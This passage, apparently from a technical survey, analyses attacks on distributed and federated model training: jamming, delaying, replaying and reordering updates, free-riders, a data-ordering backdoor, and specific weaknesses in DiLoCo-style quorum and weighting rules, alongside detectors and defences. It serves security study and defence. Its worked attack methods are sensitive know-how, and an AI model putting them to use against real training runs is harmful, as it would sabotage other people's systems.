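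When training was synchronous, the attack made it slower but barely changed final accuracy. The server waited for the jammed client, so jammed rounds averaged 243 seconds instead of 44 for a convolutional network and 195 seconds instead of 26 for a recurrent network. Total training time rose by 152% and 157%, respectively. If clean rounds took as long as in an undisturbed run, these figures imply that the attacker jammed only about a third of the convolutional network's rounds and a quarter of the recurrent network's. Final accuracy was 0.894 with jamming and 0.892 without it for the convolutional network, and 0.905 with jamming and 0.918 without it for the recurrent network. Round times returned to normal as soon as the jamming stopped.

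Under asynchronous training, the server never waited, and the jamming damaged the model. A short burst raised the convolutional network's test loss to about 4, but the loss fell back within a few updates. Continuous jamming later raised it to 6.66 above that of the undisturbed run. For the recurrent network, the attacker jammed only updates 39 to 45, but the loss kept rising for about 15 more updates and peaked near update 60. It ended only 0.16 above that of the undisturbed run, with almost the same accuracy.

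In the recurrent network's run, updates that arrived while nobody was jamming still had a loss 0.83 above normal on average, compared with 1.47 for those that arrived during jamming. Someone investigating a sudden rise in loss might therefore look at the wrong moment. Shuvo and colleagues attribute the damage to stale and partial contributions. Their experiment can't show how much of the damage each caused, because silencing one of three clients delays its updates and also removes up to a third of the data. Even without jamming, the recurrent network's accuracy was only 0.628 in the asynchronous run, compared with 0.918 in the synchronous one.

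An attacker may not need a position on the network path to slow a training run. Many data centres use RDMA, which lets one machine write directly into another's memory over the network. In *LoRDMA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sent short bursts of traffic from a few machines in such a network. Each burst filled a switch's queue, and the switch sent pause signals to its neighbours. The congestion spread, and machines that shared no link with the attacker cut their sending rates and recovered only slowly. On a real cloud cluster, the attack reduced performance by 18% to 56% in NCCL Tests, a standard benchmark of communication between processors in machine-learning training. The benchmark measures only communication, so the slowdown of an actual training run would depend on the share of time it spends communicating.

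However, synchronous training isn't always safe from error. In *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks*, Shi and Sagduyu (2022) simulated ten radio sensors that learn together to classify signals. In each round, the server averages the sensors' models and sends back the result. A sensor that doesn't receive the average continues training from its own previous model and sends that in the next round. Without an attack, the shared model reached 94.4% accuracy after 100 rounds.

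Shi and Sagduyu then jammed one sensor in every round. Blocking the updates it sent lowered accuracy to 84.8% in the worst case, because the server lost that sensor's data. Blocking the shared model on its way to the sensor lowered accuracy to 63.1%. The attacker left the sensor's updates untouched, so the server kept averaging in a model that had drifted away from the others.

The most damaging sensor to target also differed between the two attacks. Blocking a sensor's updates did the most harm when its own model was inaccurate, probably because its data were unlike the others'. Blocking the shared model from reaching a sensor did the most harm when that sensor's own model was the most accurate of the ten. For several sensors, neither attack had much effect, and one blocked download left the accuracy at 96.2%, higher than in the undisturbed run. Differences of a percentage point or two therefore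 mean little here. The network had only 14,626 parameters.

### Keeping chosen data out

To carry out the selective dropping that Severi and colleagues tested, the attacker must find the clients that hold the chosen class. The attacker can score clients by the rounds they join because the server picks a different random group each time. In one setting, 15 of 60 clients held the class and ten took part in each round. About 5.6% of rounds included none of the 15. If the model fails to improve on the class in such a round, the attacker can rule out all ten participants.

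The table shows the model's final accuracy on the chosen class when traffic was encrypted and 15 clients held examples of that class. Severi and colleagues used handwritten digits (EMNIST), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and encyclopedia articles (DBPedia).

| Dataset | No clients dropped | 5 dropped | 10 dropped | 15 dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 80% | 78% | 76% | 71% |
| FashionMNIST | 55% | 38% | 13% | 1% |
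| DBPedia | 53% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The attack on digits was weak because the attacker often chose the wrong clients. After 30 rounds, when it began dropping clients, it had identified on average fewer than 5 of the 15 relevant ones for digits, compared with 10 for articles. Severi and colleagues suggest that on harder tasks the model partly forgets a class in any round without relevant clients, which gives the attacker a clearer signal. When the attacker could read the updates, dropping 15 clients cut accuracy on the chosen digit to 2%. Encryption therefore helped substantially on digits but hardly at all on another dataset.

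The damage also depended on which class the attacker targeted. In longer runs on FashionMNIST, dropping five clients lowered accuracy on one class by just one percentage point, from 95% to 94%. Accuracy fell more on classes that few clients held. An attacker who could watch only 20 of the 60 clients still reduced accuracy on one clothing class by about 44% of its original value.

This method of identifying clients wouldn't work in a synchronous run where the same four sites report every round, because all four would always get the same score. The attacker would need to know in advance which site holds the unusual data. Asynchronous training may reveal more, because each new model version differs from the last by one site's update. An attacker who received every version and saw which site's message came before it could score the sites separately, even if the traffic were encrypted. Severi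 and colleagues did not test this case.

In one tested defence, the server uses the same scoring method to find the clients that help most with a vulnerable class, then doubles their chance of selection. The server usually has the advantage because it can see individual updates, while the attacker sees only the combined result. On one DBPedia class, dropping five clients under encryption cut accuracy from 87% to 22%, and the defence raised it to 97%. The server needs its own examples of the class it wants to protect, as well as relevant clients that the attacker has missed. A run with four permanent sites has no spare clients to select more often, and if only one site holds the relevant data, changing the selection cannot replace it.

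Some systems have no server, and the workers exchange models directly with their neighbours. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) reports a jamming experiment on such a network. With all links working, average accuracy was 0.80. After the attacker cut every incoming connection, each worker could learn only from its own data, and average accuracy fell to 0.68. The worst worker's accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.47. The paper also found that jamming was more effective when it targeted the best performers first than when it was random.

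Delays can keep a model from learning from some clients' data even if the system accepts late updates. Hard, Girgis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning*, simulated client devices that report minutes, hours or days after receiving a task, with no attacker involved. Two synchronous methods and FedBuff, an asynchronous one, all learned poorly from the most delayed clients. Two new methods improved accuracy on those clients' data. One used distillation, which trains a model to imitate another's outputs, and the other averaged the model's parameters over time. An attacker could create similar conditions by repeatedly delaying the same clients. If the server moves on as soon as a quorum has reported, the attacker only needs to hold those clients' updates until after that point.

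## What happens when updates are resent or reordered?

An update that an attacker holds back changes the model at most once, but a replayed update counts every time the server applies it. If plain SGD applies a gradient g and then k extra copies, the total change is

−(k + 1)ηg,

the same as one step on that batch at a learning rate k + 1 times as large.

In the one-parameter model with a = 0.5, the gradient from x = 8 moves the parameter to 4. Replaying that gradient once moves it to 0, the best value, so a single replay can help. A second replay moves it to −4 and a third to −8, as far from the best value as it started. Four fresh gradients would have moved it to 4, 2, 1 and then 0.5, because each would have been computed at the parameter's current value. With a = 0.01, the server would have to apply the same gradient more than 200 times to leave the parameter farther from the best value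 than it started.

In a real run, copies of a gradient also repeat the sampling error of its minibatch. The errors in 100 fresh gradients partly cancel, so they typically add up to about ten times the error in one, while the identical errors in 100 copies add up to 100 times the error in one.

A copy also becomes less appropriate as the model moves on. Suppose an attacker saves the gradient from x = 8 and replays it once after every m fresh updates. Just after each replay, the parameter settles at

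−8a / (1 − (1 − a)^m),

which is close to −8/m when am is small. With a replay after every ten fresh updates, it settles at −0.84 for a = 0.01 and at −0.80 for a = 0.001. A lower learning rate makes ordinary staleness less harmful, but it hardly helps here because it weakens the fresh corrections as much as the copies.

Momentum spreads the effect of each copy over time. In a common form, the server keeps a running total v, replaces it with 0.9v + g when a gradient g arrives, and then subtracts ηv from the parameters. A copy moves the model by ηg at once, by 0.9ηg at the next step, by 0.81ηg at the one after, and so on, for a total of 10ηg. About half of this movement comes in the first seven steps and a tenth is still to come after 22, so the copy keeps moving the model after the attacker stops. Momentum multiplies the effect of honest updates by the same factor of ten, so it does not increase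 a copy's share of the total movement.

If the server averages updates, counting a copy of one site's update reduces the weight of the others. With four sites, each normally has a weight of 25%. If the server counts a copy as a fifth update, the copied site's weight rises to 40% and each other site's falls to 20%, which biases the model if the sites hold different data. This applies when the updates are gradients or parameter differences. A replayed set of parameters would instead pull the model back towards an old version, which is a risk for some DiLoCo-style designs.

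### Old content under a new signature

A duplicate check can catch exact copies sent by an on-path attacker or a relay, but not old content that a worker sends with a new signature. The published experiments closest to replay mostly involve such workers, many of whom want to avoid work without harming the model.

A free-rider takes part in federated learning to get the finished model or a payment, but does no training. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) proposes a "delta weights" attack, in which the free-rider submits the difference between the last two versions of the shared model as its own update. This difference is the average of everyone's updates in the previous round, multiplied by the server's learning rate.

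This recycling acts like a small amount of momentum. If a share φ of the workers does it and the server's learning rate is 1, the average update in round t is

d(t) = (1 − φ)h(t) + φd(t−1),

where h(t) is the average of the honest updates. An honest update contributes 1 − φ of its value in its own round, then φ(1 − φ), then φ²(1 − φ), and these shares add up to 1. Nothing is lost in the long run, but some of the progress arrives late. One free-rider among 100 workers delays just 1% of each round's progress. Lin and colleagues expected the attack to pass any test that checks whether an update makes the model worse.

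Lin and colleagues tested detection with 100 workers and a two-layer network that recognised handwritten digits. An existing detector, DAGMM, learns what typical updates look like and gives unusual ones a high score. It missed the free-rider early in training when the server's learning rate was low, because the recycled update was then much smaller than the honest ones. The researchers then added the spread of the values in each update to the detector's inputs. The modified detector found the free-rider, even when it disguised its update with random noise, which hid it completely from the original detector. With 20 noisy free-riders, however, no cut-off score separated all of them from the honest workers.

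The attack was easier to detect when workers joined only some of the rounds. A free-rider then had to subtract two versions several rounds apart, and the difference was larger than an honest update. Both detectors found all 20 free-riders in that test.

A free-rider can also send back the model it has just received. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi studied this in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2020), for systems where the server averages the workers' parameters. An unchanged model adds no change to the average, so free-riders with a share φ of the total weight shrink each round's change to 1 − φ of what it would be without them. Fraboni and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions about the loss, that training still converges on average to the model the honest workers would have produced alone.

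Fraboni and colleagues tested the attack with five honest workers on image and text tasks. With free-riders claiming 15% of the training data, the model performed about as well as without them. At 50%, the loss fell slightly more slowly. At 90%, it fell so slowly that training didn't converge in the available rounds. Accuracy still stayed within the range of honest runs, because those runs had reached a similar accuracy early on. The server can easily catch a worker that returns exactly what it received, so they also tried adding noise that shrank over time. Final performance was again similar.

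Free-riders are harder to detect if they behave honestly at first. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) tested ten workers that all trained for two rounds before some began to cheat. Each worker also reported which parameters in one layer changed most during its training, and how often. An earlier detector, WEF-defense, added up these reports across rounds, so the honest rounds helped to hide the later cheating. When three of the ten workers recycled global updates on the handwritten-digit task, WEF-defense had an F1 score of only about 0.20 out of 1. This score combines the share of free-riders caught with the share of accusations that are correct. Using only the current round's reports didn't help against this attack.

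Nakamura's detector relies on the server also having the old models. The server uses the difference between the last two versions to simulate what a recycling worker would report, then looks for workers whose reports are similar. It also compares the workers with one another to catch other kinds of fake update. With one free-rider among ten workers, the average F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings. The remaining setting averaged 0.861 because, in one of five runs, an honest worker's report happened to resemble the simulated one. Nakamura tested recycled global updates but not workers that resend their own old updates, which the simulation isn't designed to recognise.

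*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) reports a direct test of that case, in which sixteen workers trained an image classifier in synchronous steps. After 1,000 honest steps, seven workers began sending their own gradients from 1,000 steps earlier. A public random seed determined each worker's minibatch, so another worker could recompute the gradient and check it against a digital fingerprint of the one sent. One randomly chosen checker per step and strong clipping were enough to protect training from this attack. Across all the attacks tested, the system usually banned every attacker within 150 steps. The researchers left old gradients out of a larger test on a language model because the attack was too inefficient, which fits the 2020 finding that it is weak.

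An asynchronous server can't use this check without changes. The checker needs the exact model version the worker used, so the server would have to store old versions. Even if the recomputed gradient matched the submitted one, that would show only that the submitted gradient was once genuine. The server would still have to decide whether it was too old or had already been counted.

### Copying another worker's update

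In open training runs, participants can also copy each other. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that let anyone join and paid them for useful updates. Workers put their updates in cloud storage that everyone could read, so one worker could post another's update as its own. A worker could also register several times and upload the same update under each name. Checking whether an update lowers the loss doesn't reveal the copying, because a copy lowers it exactly as much as the original.

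The Gauntlet system gives each worker its own data to train on in each round. A validator measures how much the worker's update lowers the loss on that data and on other data chosen at random. An update usually helps more on data the worker trained on, so an honest worker's score rises over time. A copied update helps about equally on both, so the copier's score stays near zero. Because the assignment changes every round, a worker who resends updates from earlier rounds should also score near zero.

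Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model over 20,000 rounds, combining updates from the 15 highest-scoring workers each round. The validator could test only five workers per round, so detection depends on a record built up over many rounds. In a separate simulation, one worker paused for three rounds, then continued from its outdated model, and its rating soon fell below that of an ordinary worker. The researchers had also tried letting workers' models drift apart, but the validator then struggled to tell a poor update from one based on a different model. Asynchronous training would face the same difficulty. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a later run that used the assigned-data test with a 72-billion-parameter model.

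### When order matters

Under plain SGD with a constant learning rate, changing the order in which the server applies gradients that workers have already computed doesn't change the total update, even if the server clips each gradient to a fixed maximum length. Order matters if the server's handling of one update depends on earlier ones, as when it sets the clipping limit from recent updates.

Reordering updates can change the result when the optimizer uses momentum. Suppose two workers send gradients of 10 and −10, the parameter starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. Plain SGD ends at 0 in either order. With momentum of 0.9, the optimizer also keeps a buffer v, which starts at 0. If the gradient of 10 arrives first, v becomes 10 and the parameter moves to −1. The second gradient changes v to 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, so the parameter moves back only to −0.9. In the opposite order, it ends at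 0.9.

If all later gradients are zero, the remaining momentum gradually brings the parameter back to 0 in both cases. Reordering the two updates therefore has a lasting effect only if something else happens before then, such as another worker fetching the model and computing a new gradient on it, or the run ending.

The table compares this with two other rules. In the third row, the server lowers the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 between the two updates. In the last row, it divides each update by 1 + τ. Both workers used the current model version, so the first update to arrive has staleness 0 and the second has staleness 1.

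| Server's rule | Result if 10 arrives first | Result if −10 arrives first | Does the difference fade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD at a constant rate | 0 | 0 | There is none |
| Momentum of 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Learning rate cut between the updates | −0.9 | 0.9 | No |
| Staleness weighting | −0.5 | 0.5 | No |

Adam depends on order in another way, because it divides each step by a running measure of how large recent gradients have been. A large gradient therefore shrinks the steps for smaller gradients that arrive after it, but not for those that arrived before it.

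Even with plain SGD, the order in which updates arrive affects the gradients workers compute next, because the server sends each worker a new model right after applying that worker's update. If worker 1's update arrives first, worker 1 computes its next gradient on a model that includes only its own update, while worker 2 uses one that includes both. Swapping the two messages reverses which worker gets the model with both updates.

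An example with two workers, A and B, shows the size of this effect. A's loss is x²/2, B's is 3(x − 2)²/2, and the parameter x starts at 4 with a learning rate of 0.1. The workers take turns, and each computes its gradient on the latest model. If A goes first, x moves to 3.6 and then 3.12. If B goes first, x moves to 3.4 and then 3.06. If both had computed their gradients at x = 4, x would have ended at 3 in either order.

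*The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) proves that for smooth losses this gap is approximately proportional to the square of the learning rate. *Commutator Memory* (2026) writes the formula out in full as

θ(AB) − θ(BA) = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + O(η³).

Here θ(AB) is the result when A's update is applied first, g is each worker's gradient at the starting point, and H is its Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. In the example, the Hessians are 1 and 3 and the gradients are 4 and 6, so the formula gives 0.01 × (3 × 4 − 1 × 6) = 0.06, the gap between 3.12 and 3.06. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth makes this gap 100 times smaller.

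With momentum, the gap shrinks only in proportion to the learning rate, as in the example with gradients of 10 and −10. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026) reports the same change for the order of training data. So at a low learning rate, reordering updates gives an attacker more influence over a server that uses momentum than over one that uses plain SGD. Small differences can also grow. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) notes that a neural network's loss has many low regions, so order can affect which one the model ends up in.

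### Reordering the training data

The best-known experiments on order, by Shumailov and colleagues in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, reorder training data, not network messages. The attacker controls the data feed but doesn't add or alter any examples or labels. It trains a second model on the same data to estimate how difficult each example is for the victim model, then arranges the examples accordingly, for instance from easiest to hardest.

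Their analysis extends the two-step formula to a whole epoch. Every pair of minibatches adds a term of size η² that depends on which came first. With 50,000 images and minibatches of 64, an epoch has 782 steps and about 305,000 pairs. Random shuffling keeps the combined effect of these terms close to average, but an attacker can choose an order in which many of them have effects in the same direction.

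The researchers tested the attacks on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a set of news articles, AGNews. Changing only the order of complete minibatches reduced accuracy by between 0 and about 15%. Regrouping the examples into new minibatches did much more damage, but an attacker on the network has no equivalent of this, because each update already combines the examples its worker chose.

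Shumailov and colleagues also used data order to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern. The attacker computes the gradient that doctored images would produce, then picks unaltered images whose combined gradient is similar. On a CIFAR-10 model, the backdoor worked 99% of the time with doctored images. With unaltered images, it averaged 91% if the attacker could see the victim's parameters and 68% if not, with wide variation between runs.

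An attacker who reorders updates has far fewer choices. With four sites and one update in progress at each, there are only 24 possible orders, and an on-path attacker can't read the gradients to find the most harmful order. A relay that stores unencrypted updates could choose from more orders, but the updates it held longest would become the most stale.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) builds on this attack and shows that different datasets can produce nearly the same training steps, so a record of those steps doesn't prove which data a developer used. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) covers attacks on the random numbers that machine-learning programs use for shuffling and other tasks, and presents RNGGuard, a system for enforcing rules on where those numbers come from.

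*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes a defence against data-ordering attacks. The developer must use a random order that depends on the complete dataset, so changing a single bit of one example produces an entirely different order. The developer must also fix the data before knowing the model's parameters at each step, and so can't choose examples to produce a particular gradient. In distributed training, this would control the order in which each worker reads its data, but an attacker on the network could still reorder the workers' updates on their way to the server.

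## Where are DiLoCo-style runs exposed?

A DiLoCo run gives an attacker few messages to hold, copy or reorder, but each message carries hundreds of steps of training. In the original method, each worker m starts a round from the shared parameters θ(t), where t counts the exchanges so far, and reaches θ_m after H local steps. With M workers, the outer gradients and their average are

Δ_m = θ(t) − θ_m,
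Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M)/M.

The outer optimiser then applies Δ to the shared model. It is SGD with Nesterov momentum, which in its common form is

v(t+1) = μv(t) + Δ,
θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(Δ + μv(t+1)).

Here v is a decaying sum of past outer gradients, μ sets how slowly they decay, and η is the outer learning rate. Douillard and colleagues compared several outer optimisers and chose this one, with η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9.

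In DiLoCo's main run, each worker sent 128 messages, and holding one back would have affected 500 local steps, compared with one in ordinary training. Momentum also prolongs the effect. With that run's settings, an outer gradient immediately moves the model by 1.33 times its share of the average, and by 7 times that share in total. Half of the total movement takes six rounds, and nine-tenths takes 21 rounds, about a sixth of the run.

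DiLoCo's workers apply the inner learning rate before they send their outer gradients, so the server can't replace an outdated rate with the current one. Douillard and colleagues kept the outer rate constant because outer gradients shrink as the inner rate falls. If an attacker replayed an early outer gradient near the end of training, it could be much larger than the honest ones, and the server would not scale it down.

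A delay attack on this version stalls every site. Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* that a common way of averaging, in which workers pass partial sums around a ring, runs only as fast as the slowest link. It can also abort when a single link fails, forcing the workers to retry.

A run can avoid the stall by continuing when messages are missing. Douillard and colleagues tested this by randomly discarding up to half of the outer gradients. Even when each worker had a different kind of text, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, spiked temporarily but ended only 2.1% higher. A worker whose message was lost continued from its own parameters, so a later message could still include that work. Random loss is much milder than a targeted attack. At a loss rate of 50%, the chance of losing all of a worker's messages in any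 given ten consecutive exchanges is about one in a thousand, but an attacker could block the same worker in all 128 exchanges.

### Exchanges that arrive late by design

Later versions let workers continue training while messages travel. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) divide the model into fragments of a few layers and exchange one fragment at a time. After sending a fragment, workers train for a fixed number of steps. They then use the average of what they all sent to compute a new shared version of the fragment, and blend it with their own. The researchers recommend an overlap of at most five steps, although the loss hardly changed at overlaps of up to ten.

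Kale, Douillard and Donchev (2025), in *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo*, extend the delay to a whole round. Simply applying the previous round's average made the model noticeably worse. In their "eager" version, each worker therefore replaces its own part of that average with its newest outer gradient:

(Δ_m from this round + the other workers' Δ from the previous round) / M.

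With two workers, half of this average is still one round old, and with eight workers, seven-eighths is. DiLoCoX, a framework for training across decentralised clusters, also delays each exchange by one round.

These designs fix the age of an exchange in advance. Delaying a message doesn't make it staler, because the workers wait for it if it hasn't arrived by the planned step. In one test by Kale and colleagues, a local step took 0.08 seconds and a round had 30 steps, so a message could take up to 2.4 seconds without holding up the workers. An attacker who made it take longer would stall the run.

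*LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) overlaps a full round of communication with training without using old outer gradients. It does not handle slow or failed workers, so a long enough delay would stall it too. In a timing test with a 500-million-parameter model, the local steps of each round took 51.6 seconds, while communication took 49.4 seconds at 0.5 gigabits per second and 5.3 seconds at 5 gigabits per second. An attacker would therefore have to delay communication by about 2 seconds on the slower network, or about 46 on the faster one, to make every worker wait.

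### Quorum and grace window in Decoupled DiLoCo

Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes this waiting. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* calls the workers learners and the server a syncer. In its experiments, the model has 24 fragments and the server merges one at each step, so each fragment is merged every 24 steps. The experiments cover hardware faults but no attacks, so the effects of delay, replay and reordering described below are inferences from the published algorithm.

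Each worker trains without waiting for the others. After every step, it sends metadata containing its step number. For each fragment, the metadata also includes how many steps the worker has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received that fragment from the server.

When a fragment is due, the server waits for reports from a quorum of at least K of the M workers. To stall the server, an attacker would have to hold back reports from M − K + 1 workers. With four workers, that means one worker if K = 4 but all four if K = 1, which is the setting in most of the experiments. If the server stalled, the workers would keep training, but their models would drift apart.

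Once the server has its quorum, it uses any spare time to wait for more workers. The spare time, or slack, is

slack = 2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronise the fragment),

where the 2 is the number of steps over which the system overlaps communication with training. The extra wait, called the grace window, is at most a fraction γ of the slack, with γ below 1. Suppose that a step takes 2 seconds, the quorum 0.5 seconds and synchronisation 1.5 seconds. The slack is then 2 seconds, and with γ = 0.9 the window lasts up to 1.8 seconds. Holding a report for about two seconds could therefore be enough to keep a worker out of a merge, and so short a delay would be unlikely to break the connection.

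The server leaves the missing worker out and continues. The algorithm raises no alarm, but the system records which workers took part in each merge, so an operator could look for one that is often missing. The pseudo-code doesn't tie a report to a specific merge, so a late report might count towards the next one. The server would then ask for the fragment as it stood at the reported step, and the worker would contribute slightly old parameters. To exclude a worker from every merge, an attacker would have to keep that worker's reports out of every window, most simply by blocking them.

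If the attacker blocks only the worker's outgoing messages, the worker still receives new fragments from the server. Each one overwrites the worker's own version of that fragment, erasing its training since the last exchange. The site's chips would look fully busy, but none of their work would reach the shared model.

The order in which reports arrive within the window makes no difference, because the server averages them all together. Reordering matters only if it moves a report past the end of the window, which has the same effect as a delay.

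The test of a 2-billion-parameter model with eight workers on two generations of chips involved no attacker, but it gives some idea of the harm done when most workers miss most merges. With a quorum of one and no grace window, the server usually merged only one worker's fragment at a time.

| Server's rule | Average score on text tasks | Average score on vision tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight workers | 54.4 | 37.6 |
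| Continue after one, without a grace window | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Continue after one, with a grace window | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The grace window restored most of the lost performance. An attacker who kept the same seven workers out of every merge would also leave the server with only one worker's update at a time. This could do more harm than in the experiment, where different workers took turns, because the shared model would learn from only one worker's data.

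### How a cut-off worker gains weight

The server next fetches the fragment's parameters from each worker that reported in time. The pseudo-code sets no time limit for this transfer. An attacker might let a worker's short report through and then hold back the much larger fragment, which would delay the merge for everyone. A working system could avoid this by abandoning the transfer and setting the worker's weight to zero.

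Each worker's weight in the merge is

w = tokens × (tokens / steps),

using the counts from its report. The first factor is the amount of data processed, and the second favours workers that process more data per step. If every step uses the same number of tokens, the weight is proportional to the number of steps since the worker last received the fragment. A slow worker that has taken 12 steps counts half as much as one that has taken 24.

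These counts return to zero only when a new version of the fragment arrives from the server. An attacker could therefore make one worker's weight grow by blocking the server's messages to that worker while letting the worker's own messages through. The table shows the effect with four workers of equal speed, ignoring the short delay before each new version arrives.

| Versions of the fragment missed in a row | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
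|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps since the worker last received it | 24 | 48 | 96 | 240 |
| Worker's share of the merge | 25% | 40% | 57% | 77% |

Meanwhile, the cut-off worker would train alone from an old version of the model, like the sensor in Shi and Sagduyu's simulation that could not receive the shared model.

Two features of the real system might limit this attack. Each message carries a vector clock, which lists the latest step its sender has recorded for every other part of the system, so the server could detect that the worker had fallen behind. A worker that has been cut off for too long must also fetch a recent copy of the model before it contributes again. But the attacker still lets the worker's reports through, so the server might not treat the worker as cut off.

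### Replaying parameters and replaying differences

Workers send parameter differences in the original DiLoCo, whereas in Decoupled DiLoCo they send the parameters themselves, which the server compares with its current ones. A replay therefore affects the two systems differently.

Suppose a model has one parameter, which increases by 1 each round, and the server gives four workers equal weight. The shared value is now 10, and the honest workers have each moved their copies to 11. The attacker has kept one worker's message from the first round, when that worker moved its copy from 0 to 1, and sends it again in place of the worker's new message.

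If the message contains a difference, it represents a step forward of one unit, and the average is still +1. The replay therefore does no harm in this example, but it would if the model had since passed its best value, because it repeats an old push forward.

If the message contains parameters, it gives the value 1. The server compares this with 10 and treats the message as a move of −9. Three honest contributions of +1 and one of −9 average to

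(1 + 1 + 1 − 9) / 4 = −1.5,

so the shared value falls to 8.5, assuming an outer learning rate of 1 and no momentum. If the attacker sent the same message in every round, the value would settle at 4 and stay there, with three honest workers pushing forward and one old message pulling back.

Replayed parameters pull the model back harder the further it has moved, whereas a replayed difference stays the same size however old it is. Parameters that arrive late have the same effect as replayed ones, on a smaller scale. Suppose a worker moved from 7 to 8, but its message reached the server when the shared value was 10. Its contribution would be −2, and the model would advance by only 0.25 in that round. Decoupled DiLoCo stresses that its method never applies a gradient computed on an earlier version of the model, but old parameters can still enter a merge and pull the model back.

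The system uses plain averaging only for the embedding, the part of the model that turns tokens into lists of numbers. For the other parts, it averages the lengths of the workers' outer gradients separately from their directions, then multiplies the two results. An old message therefore can't dominate the direction just because its parameters are far from the current ones, but it still affects the length. In the example, the lengths 1, 1, 1 and 9 average to 3. Three of the four directions point forward, so the model would move forward by three units instead of one.

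In a real model, the workers' outer gradients are nearly perpendicular, so the honest directions wouldn't offset the old one as well as they do in the example. If all four directions in the example were perpendicular, the replay would pull the model back by 1.5 units along the old direction, compared with 2.25 under plain averaging. The step along each honest direction would also be three times as long as without the replay.

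An attacker on the network could recognise the fragment containing the embedding even in encrypted traffic, because it is much larger than the others. The server merges fragments in a fixed cycle, so the attacker could then count messages to work out which fragment each one contains, and delay chosen parts of the model without having the keys. Replaying old parameters would usually require a compromised worker, host or relay.

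### Old versions sent back to workers

After merging a fragment, the server applies the outer step and broadcasts the new version with its step number. A worker overwrites its own copy as soon as the broadcast arrives. This normally happens about two steps after the worker sent its parameters, so the worker loses about two of every 24 steps of training on that fragment. If an attacker delayed the broadcast by ten more steps, the worker would lose about twelve, or half its training on the fragment.

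The published pseudo-code does not check whether an arriving fragment has a later step number than the version it replaces. An old broadcast that arrived after a newer one would therefore restore the old version. The worker would train from that version for up to 24 steps and return the result at the next merge, which would pull the shared fragment back toward the old version. This could happen even if the worker was honest and its reply was new.

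The worker's other 23 fragments would still be current, so it would be training a model whose fragments came from different times. Some mixing of ages is normal, because the server updates the fragments in turn, but a replay could make one fragment thousands of steps older than the rest. The real system has more protection than the pseudo-code, because its channels deliver messages in the order they were sent and workers could use its vector clocks to reject an old version.

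The system also replays some messages on purpose. When the server saves a checkpoint (a copy of the run's state from which training can resume), it includes messages that were still in transit. After a restart, it processes them as if the workers had just sent them again. Any protection against duplicates has to allow for these replays.

An attacker could also delay training when a worker recovers from a long interruption. The returning worker copies the parameters and inner optimiser state from another worker, which together are about three times the size of the model. It stores the server's new broadcasts during the copy and applies them afterwards. The rest of the system can keep training for up to 24 steps during the transfer, but a slower transfer can make it wait. An attacker who controlled one site's link could cut the site off long enough to force a recovery and then slow the copy,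 which might stall the other sites too.

### The failure simulations

Google's engineers tested Decoupled DiLoCo with simulated hardware failures. They assumed that each chip fails about once a year, so a system with 1.2 million chips has a failure roughly every 26 seconds. The simulator picked failures at random, removed the affected group of chips and returned it after a random delay. The real training runs used far fewer chips, and the engineers reduced batch sizes to match the simulated chip losses.

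With eight workers, the simulated system spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 58% for synchronous training that can continue on fewer chips. At least one worker was training at all times. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained through this pattern of failures, averaged 69.8 on text tasks, the same as without failures, and 58.6 on vision tasks, compared with 58.8 without failures. Douillard also reports that the system kept training after losing entire workers and let them rejoin when they returned.

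These tests model random faults rather than attackers. Random faults affect all eight workers about equally, so each still contributes most of the time. An attacker could instead exclude the same worker from every merge, perhaps the one with the most unusual data, or send old parameters into a run with no hardware failures.

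## Which attacks do sequence numbers and freshness checks stop?

Sequence numbers prevent a receiver from accepting the same message twice, and freshness checks catch messages that are too old. Secure network connections already number their packets or records, but only within a single connection. A training run has to number the updates themselves, because an update may travel over several connections or wait in storage between them.

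### Numbers on the network link

TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, divides a stream of data into records of at most 16 kilobytes and numbers them. As Rescorla explains in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026), sender and receiver each keep their own count, without sending it over the network, and mix it into the encryption of every record. If the receiver expects record 501 but gets record 500 again, or gets record 502 early, decryption fails and the receiver closes the connection. An attacker on the path therefore can't replay, skip or reorder records, although the attempt may break the connection.

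However, the standard doesn't guarantee that data will arrive within any set time. A 4-gigabyte update fills nearly 250,000 records, and the server can't use it until the last record arrives. An attacker can therefore delay the whole update by holding back only the final packets and every attempt to resend them.

IPsec protects individual packets, which can arrive out of order even without an attacker. *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Kent, 2005) therefore defines a sliding window for the receiver. The right edge of the window is the highest packet number the receiver has verified. The receiver rejects packets numbered below the window and keeps a list of those it has already received inside it. With the default window of 64 packets and a highest number of 1,000, the window covers 937 to 1,000.

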